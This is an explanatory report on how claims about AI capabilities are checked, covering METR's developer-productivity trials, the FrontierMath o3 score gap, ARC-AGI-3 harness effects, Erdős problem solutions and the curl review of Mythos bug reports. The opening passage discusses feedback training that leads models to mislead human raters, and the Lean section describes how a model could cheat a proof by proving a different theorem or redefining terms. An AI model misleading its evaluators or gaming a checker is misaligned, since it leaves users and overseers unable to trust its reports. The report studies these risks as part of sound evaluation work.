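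They repaired one of the two versions of the story task, using a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading effect disappeared. The effect was also absent when they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, so the original result seems fragile for reasons beyond the cuts. They did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model. The cuts affected only about a third of the programming problems.

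Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't read everything either. This fairly describes many raters, but the paper doesn't mention these limits, and a developer would normally try to avoid them. The percentages therefore don't show how much ordinary feedback training misleads people. The critics accept the general risk and say that training on users' feedback has already caused this problem in real products.

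### METR's trial of coding assistants

Judging how much time a tool saved is harder than rating an answer one has just read, because the user has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the tool. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well programmers make this estimate and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

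METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and noted how long each task took.

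Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't choose easier ones for the AI condition. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The estimate also adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks, because the ones with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the slowdown would have been 34%.

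| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even at 2% the developers' estimate was wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

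### What the developers could and could not judge

The measured result also relies on self-reports, since the developers timed their own work. But writing down that a task took two hours is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions, and METR could compare the reported times with the screen recordings.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the effect of the tool. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

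The developers had little chance of noticing that mistake while they worked. Each did about 15 tasks on average, roughly half of them with AI allowed, and nobody did the same task both ways. When some tasks take minutes and others take hours, a 19% slowdown is very hard to see in such a small sample. They probably reported a gain, rather than no change, because they stayed close to what they had expected. Their estimate afterwards was only four points below their forecast.

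In the 74 recordings that METR analysed in detail, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may also have made the time seem shorter. METR found no clear evidence that the lower effort caused the slowdown.

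METR looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The tools were also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Several of these conditions don't hold for a beginner or someone starting a new program. METR warned against generalising from these 16 developers to all programmers, or from those tools to later ones.

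People who complained about garbled output from Claude had seen the fault on their screens. The developers in METR's trial were judging cause and effect, which is much harder, and their programming expertise didn't make them good at it.

### The follow-up in 2026

METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025 and soon tried to update the result. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data were unreliable.

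Tasks took the ten returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but the intervals include small slowdowns. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speedup and suggests that the effect ranges from about 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks.

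The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

This kind of selection can hide most of a gain. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the measured saving is 5%. Over all ten tasks, the saving is about 50%, from 38 hours to about 19.

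One developer also didn't finish any of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on something else, and had trouble saying how long each had taken. METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and that developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It based that view largely on conversations with participants, though it warned that participants' estimates of the speedup can be quite unreliable.

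### Surveys, work records and a fixed task

In a more careful survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about the speed and value of their work. AI might let a researcher build an interactive chart in a tenth of the time, but that adds little value if the project hardly needs the chart. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Across three questions about value, the median estimates were that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

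METR had reasons to doubt these answers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

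Developers use such surveys to assess how much AI is speeding up their own research. According to METR, the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the one for Claude Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers.

Work records avoid the problem of asking people to imagine working without AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the code needed revision. A programmer may therefore be right about writing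 code faster but overestimate the benefit to the company, because the extra time colleagues spend checking the code offsets some of the time saved.

In November 2026 METR tried another design, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant spent eight hours on the same task, speeding up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, because METR chose the task, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't measure how much time either one saves compared with no AI.

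## OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath rerun

A test with an answer key doesn't rely on people's guesses about how good a model is or how much time it saved them. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun the test and compare the result with the developer's. In April 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reran FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it had created, on OpenAI's o3. The model scored about 10%, compared with the more than 25% OpenAI had announced.

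A rerun can confirm or refute a published score only if it uses the same questions and the same model, not a variant with the same name. The tester also has to know the original test setup, because a model that can run code and reason for an hour will usually beat the same model answering immediately. The rerun also needs enough questions and attempts to rule out luck. Epoch's rerun differed from OpenAI's test in its questions, its setup and, as it turned out, its model.

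### From 25% to 10%

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, months before the public could use it. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored less than 2%. The benchmark's problems were new and unpublished, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours.

The score alarmed some people who follow AI closely. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office, describes asking Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, about it the next day. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post concludes that they had read too much into the score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, FrontierMath's base set ranges from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, so a model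 can score 25% without solving many of the hardest.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own FrontierMath result for the model on 18 April. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy between OpenAI's and Epoch's results as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

### Could the gap be luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. If a model would solve a share *p* of all such questions, its score on *n* of them will typically miss *p* by about one standard error:

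standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error for a score of 10% on 290 problems is 1.8 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a margin of ±2% for a Google model with that score. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for other scores and numbers of problems.

| Number of questions | Score of 10% or 90% | Score of 25% or 75% | Score of 50% |
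|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap of less than about twice that figure could easily be luck. For two models that score around 50% on separate sets of 300 questions, the threshold is about 8 points.

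OpenAI's 25% came from 180 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Epoch's score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tries.

A smaller gap can be convincing if both models answered the same questions, because the questions that both solved or both missed then drop out of the comparison. Suppose two models take the same 290 problems, and the first solves 25 that the second misses but misses 10 that the second solves. The gap is only 5 points, but that is about two and a half times its standard error of 2 points. If the models had taken different questions and scored near 50%, the same gap could easily have been due to chance. Readers can make the stronger comparison only if the tester publishes each model's result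 on every question.

### The model, the computing power or the questions

Epoch AI offered three possible reasons for the discrepancy. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness or given o3 more computing power. The different problem sets might also explain it, since OpenAI used 180 problems from November 2024 and Epoch used 290 from February 2025.

The choice of questions probably can't explain the whole gap. Epoch's 10% corresponds to about 29 solved problems. If the later collection contains all 180 older problems, and every problem the released o3 solved was one of them, the model would have scored 16% on the older set. The later collection also includes ten problems that Epoch made public and left out of its test. If all ten came from the older set and o3 would have solved every one, its score would rise to 22%. Even with these very generous assumptions, that is below OpenAI's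 figure.

Another reason the scores differed is that OpenAI and Epoch tested different variants of o3. ARC Prize had tested the December model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and when the public o3 came out, OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it was a different model. The December model handled only text, while the released one could also work with images. Two variants of Maverick had similarly shared a name on Arena in the same month as o3's public release.

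Computing power may also have mattered. The December model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with limited computing and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limit. In its own FrontierMath runs, Epoch limits the number of tokens a model can use to reason and run Python code. It raised that limit tenfold, to a million tokens, in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. The April 2025 o3 could therefore probably use far fewer tokens than a model tested today.

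The number of attempts is another hidden setting. A model that solves a problem with probability *q* on each try will solve it at least once in *k* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. At *q* = 10%, ten tries give a 65% chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, but 17% across both runs because each solved some problems the other missed. A developer that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds will report a higher score than an outsider who allows one attempt, even if they use the same model.

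Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes, because the company never released the December model. OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the model and settings it used. But customers who assumed it applied to the o3 released in April would have expected too much, and Epoch's 10% was the better guide for them.

### OpenAI owned the questions

A month after the demonstration, a dispute over FrontierMath's funding made the 25% score look more doubtful. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know this.

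Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

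The fear was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. According to The Decoder, Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

A company that promises not to train on the problems can still benefit from seeing the questions and answers, because it can try several versions of a model or harness and keep the one that scores best. Arena's critics complained about this selection effect, and an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

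The solutions that Epoch withholds give a partial check. If a model has memorised answers, it should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problem set | Solutions OpenAI has | Score on those | Solutions Epoch withholds | Score on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
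| Tier 4 (hardest) | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

The first row fits the suspicion, and the second shows a gap in the opposite direction. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The 10-point gap in the first row is only 1.3 times its standard error. The 30-point gap in the second is based on very few problems. If there were no real difference, an exact test gives about a 7% chance of a result at least that extreme.

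There is no sign of memorisation here, but the check is weak. With 53 withheld solutions, an unfair advantage has to reach about 15 points before we can distinguish it from noise. If o3 had memorised most of the solutions, it should have scored far above 10%, or even 25%. Wholesale cheating is therefore unlikely, but subtler help is still possible.

### Errors in the benchmark

Both o3 scores came from a question set with many more errors than Epoch AI first estimated. Epoch later recalled estimating, when it released FrontierMath, that 7% of the problems had errors, such as a fatally ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

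The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch repaired 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's digest of Epoch's posts, reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

A rerun can't find mistakes in the answer key, because the developer and the outsider will both mark the same correct answers as wrong and their scores will agree. In one of the public problems, a mistake in the wording went unnoticed while several models correctly answered the question as written and were marked wrong. The comparison between models was more reliable than the scores themselves, presumably because the faulty problems lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts.

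Scores have risen quickly since o3. GPT-5.4 Pro, tested before the correction, reached 50% on the base set and 38% on Tier 4. The 98% in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra was for the corrected Tier 4, which has only 43 problems, so Astra missed about one, and the test can no longer be used to rank the best models. Epoch has since turned to problems that no human has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

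### Two correct scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

In the o3 case, the model, the questions and the setup may all have changed between the two scores. Results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show the effect of the setup alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's systems and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize verified both scores.

Part of the difference comes from memory, as OpenAI had argued in July. The standard harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning and, once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest messages. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific features to keep the comparison fair.

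ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much the harness changes the effect of other settings. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort allowed. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. On the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its plans into the notes it keeps, but ARC Prize did not test that.

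ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and treats them as separate measures. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the adapted harness supports the claim that the model can solve these games when it runs roughly as it does in OpenAI's own products. Its 70.3% on the standard harness is comparable with other companies' standard scores.

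The choice of harness even changes which company is ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 81.2%, about 11 points above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which puts OpenAI ahead by about 2 points. The Fable figure is far above its standard score, so it evidently comes from an adapted harness too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the widest gap of the three between harnesses, with 97.5% on an adapted one and 49.8% on the standard one.

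A change of harness can also distort comparisons over time. The results table shows a rise of 92 points in two months, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which produced the July score, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like rise was 55 points. That is still a very large improvement, and a reader who noticed only the change of harness might wrongly dismiss it.

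Using the same harness for every model can also favor some models over others. When the harness deletes stored reasoning, a model trained to rely on it loses more performance than a model that writes everything down. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model works with that harness. The adapted score is more relevant to buyers whose own software keeps the reasoning, while the standard score may be more relevant to those who need to switch between providers.

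### Reflection 70B

Someone with the right harness can repeat either of the two ARC-AGI-3 scores. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced scores that outsiders couldn't repeat. He presented Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as the best open model in the world, and published its weights.

Within days, Artificial Analysis and others had run the downloaded model and got much lower scores, in some tests below those of the Llama model it came from. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload, released new files and gave some testers private access to a version on a server. That version did better, but the testers could not check what the server was running. Shumer later apologised. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, found that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated some of the original scores.

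In both cases the developer pointed to a different version of the model. Outsiders could test that explanation for Reflection because Shumer had promised to publish the version that produced the scores. The new files didn't reproduce them. OpenAI made no such promise about the December o3. Its explanation is more plausible, since ARC Prize had itself tested the December model, but outsiders can't reproduce the 25%.

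### What reruns cost and which models they miss

ARC Prize's twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of effort on two harnesses, cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each and about $359,000 in all. Adamczewski and Bloom budget up to about $20,000 per model for a single pass through 68 problems. Greater precision is also expensive, because halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and hard problems take specialists a long time to write and check.

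Companies with a stake in the scores often pay for benchmarks and independent tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits. Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, so the payment evidently didn't lead to a flattering result.

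Reruns can also go wrong for technical reasons. When Epoch tested Grok 4, network errors affected 8 of the 48 hardest problems, and Epoch generally had to mark those as failures. An outsider's score may therefore be lower because of a bad connection. Epoch lists such errors, which lets readers judge how much they matter.

Keeping the questions secret is also difficult, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the developer the questions. Epoch avoided this with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it on the servers of Fireworks, a hosting company. So many requests failed there that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the margin of error larger. Outside hosting is possible only for models with public weights, so testers of closed models have to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

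Independent testers can't run unreleased models, or restricted ones such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, unless the developer gives them access, as OpenAI did when it let Epoch test GPT-5.4 early. Safety tests are even harder to repeat, because developers often run them on a version the public can't get, such as GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards. If the model has produced something that can be checked without running it, such as a mathematical proof, outsiders can check it themselves. Otherwise, they depend on the developer to admit a reviewer, as Anthropic has done with METR.

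## Erdős problems and software flaws: claims checked by experts who read the output

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician who kept the list of these problems replied that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Within a year, he and others had confirmed that AI models had solved much harder problems. Software maintainers have also checked bug reports from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that few people could use, but the results were less clear.

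### Ten problems "listed as open"

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of mathematical questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to track which ones were still unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of those solutions were years old.

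On this site, "open" meant that Bloom personally knew of no paper that solved the problem, as he explained in remarks reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*. For a famous conjecture, that is nearly the same as being unsolved, because everyone in the field would have heard of a solution. But somebody may have settled an obscure question decades ago in a paper that doesn't mention Erdős.

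In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the Erdős problems, and it pointed him to a paper with the answer. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then found old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American. Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, The Decoder reported.

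Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted in Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). Executives at rival companies helped the correction spread. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote "this is embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta made a joke at OpenAI's expense. Weil deleted his post. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, conceded that "only solutions in the literature were found".

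The papers were real and did solve the problems, so the mistake was calling the problems "unsolved". Bloom could show that without running GPT-5. The search was still useful. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems on the site to "solved", mostly by finding old papers. Weil would have been right to claim only that GPT-5 could find solutions a specialist had overlooked.

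### Checking the first new solutions

On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto said this had now happened to him twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

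By 4 January the two had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier one. The mathematician Terence Tao, a regular on the site, wrote that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Tao added that earlier papers had proved similar results by similar methods. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians willing to check them.

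Tao also started a public page that records what AI tools have contributed to each problem. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of attempts, including failed ones. *Problem Hunting with LLMs* explains the database's review labels, which include "incorrect", "trivial" and "technicality". The last is for an answer that fits the wording of a problem but not its intention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that in early 2026 the database showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems.

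Checking proofs by hand takes a lot of expert time. First Proof, a project that gave AI systems ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept private, needed 30 referees for 39 submissions. Many people therefore ask for proofs to be formalised in Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks them.

A model could cheat in a Lean proof by proving a slightly different theorem, or by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. To guard against this, Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker called Comparator for their 68 Erdős problems. It checks the theorem and every definition behind it against a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel.

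A person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the original question. In May 2026 a DeepMind team announced that its AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The proofs were valid, but both figures counted formal statements in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from only seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Two others remain open because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and proved only a variant of the other.

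### From one conjecture to hundreds

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Nine mathematicians assessed the proof in a companion paper released with the announcement. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* noted that Bloom was one of them. Another, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

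OpenAI had chosen these experts, but several qualified their praise. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically much richer than a counterexample. Other mathematicians could also read the proof and soon used related techniques on other problems. Bloom and three colleagues used them to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

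On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company took advice from an independent group of mathematicians and set up a procedure for revising papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for new mathematics.

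One 199-page paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The theorem's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function. A mathematician can compare it with the claim in minutes and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof. Soon afterwards Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the nontrivial zeros on a single line. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that checking their Lean proof took less than 48 hours.

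Bloom had picked the 68 problems in August for their difficulty and interest. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives his rough estimate that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release.

### How curl's maintainers judged Mythos

A bug report is more open to dispute than a Lean proof. Maintainers can usually confirm that the bug exists, but whether it endangers anyone is a matter of judgement.

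Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in most phones and cars. He signed up for access to Mythos but never got it. Instead, someone with access scanned curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report.

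The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team cut the list to one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, reported another 45. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts on these in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses.

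| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos report, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

In November, the scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The May report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms.

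Stenberg concluded in May that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had removed the easier bugs first, that few programs have had as much security testing as curl, and that Mythos might do much better on other software. The result is good evidence that Mythos did not find a large number of serious flaws in curl, but weak evidence about its general ability.

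Maintainers can judge the flaws in a report but not those it missed. Curl fixed dozens more flaws in the following months. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 for a single release in October, one of high severity. Some may be in code written after the scan, but Mythos probably missed others.

The maintainers also have an interest in the verdicts, since a confirmed vulnerability means more work and looks worse than an ordinary bug. Stenberg says the project has deliberately raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. But curl now handles most reports in public, so anyone who thinks the team has dismissed a real danger can object.

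The bigger difficulty is the number of reports. Stenberg says AI-generated reports of invented flaws have almost disappeared since spring 2026, and long, mostly accurate reports have replaced them. These take longer to assess than obvious nonsense. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, but by October Stenberg described them as overloaded again.

### Giving the same code to other models

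Curl's experience doesn't show whether a publicly available model would have found the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this for the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. He gave the relevant code to small, cheap models with public weights, and they recovered much of Mythos's analysis. Fort works for AISLE, which sells AI security analysis and benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

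Fort's models had an easier task than Mythos, which had to find the flaw in a large body of code. They were given a short extract that contained it. A reader pointed out in the discussion of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* that the models flagged the flaw in 18 of 18 tests but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18. If one extract in a thousand contained a real flaw, a model with those error rates would produce about 670 false alarms for every flaw it found, and somebody like Stenberg would have to read them.

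Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, varied how much help the models got. In its *Needles and haystacks*, no model except Mythos found the flaw when given the whole file, which Semgrep says is how Anthropic had tested Mythos. The other models came closer when Semgrep narrowed the search to the function with the flaw, but they found it reliably only when given a precise description of how it worked. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that these models included Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It also says that people often cited Fort's study as showing more than it had claimed.

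Fort responds to the search problem by arguing that many adequate models looking everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. That could work if another step filters out the false alarms, and AISLE says its own system's results prove that it does. AISLE compared itself with Anthropic and counted three published vulnerabilities credited to each company in the same release cycle of one operating system. The maintainers gave these credits independently, but the counts leave out anything either company has found and not yet made public. They also measure the work of a whole company, including its staff, rather than that of a model.

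Neither Fort nor Semgrep tested how well other models turn a flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that Mythos might still have an advantage there. The UK's AI Security Institute made the most direct comparison, evaluating both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reported in May that the institute had found them comparable, and GPT-5.5 was available to the public. So Mythos probably did lead in April, at least over the models Semgrep tried, but not for long.

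### Failed attempts, human help and cost

A correct proof shows that somebody solved the problem, but not how many others the model failed to solve. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, that "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI published ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra that August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. His remark, as reported in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, doesn't include how many.

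In October, OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The model got results on 372 of them, or about 9%, but Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of those, which is about 6% of the total. Neither rate is much help in predicting how the model would do on other problems unless OpenAI also explains how it chose the 4,000.

It is harder to check how much humans helped. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, and said that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure. A mathematician who suggests the right method in a prompt may have done the hardest part, and readers can't tell that from the finished proof. They also can't tell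 how the model behaved while producing it, so safety reviewers need more access than mathematicians do.

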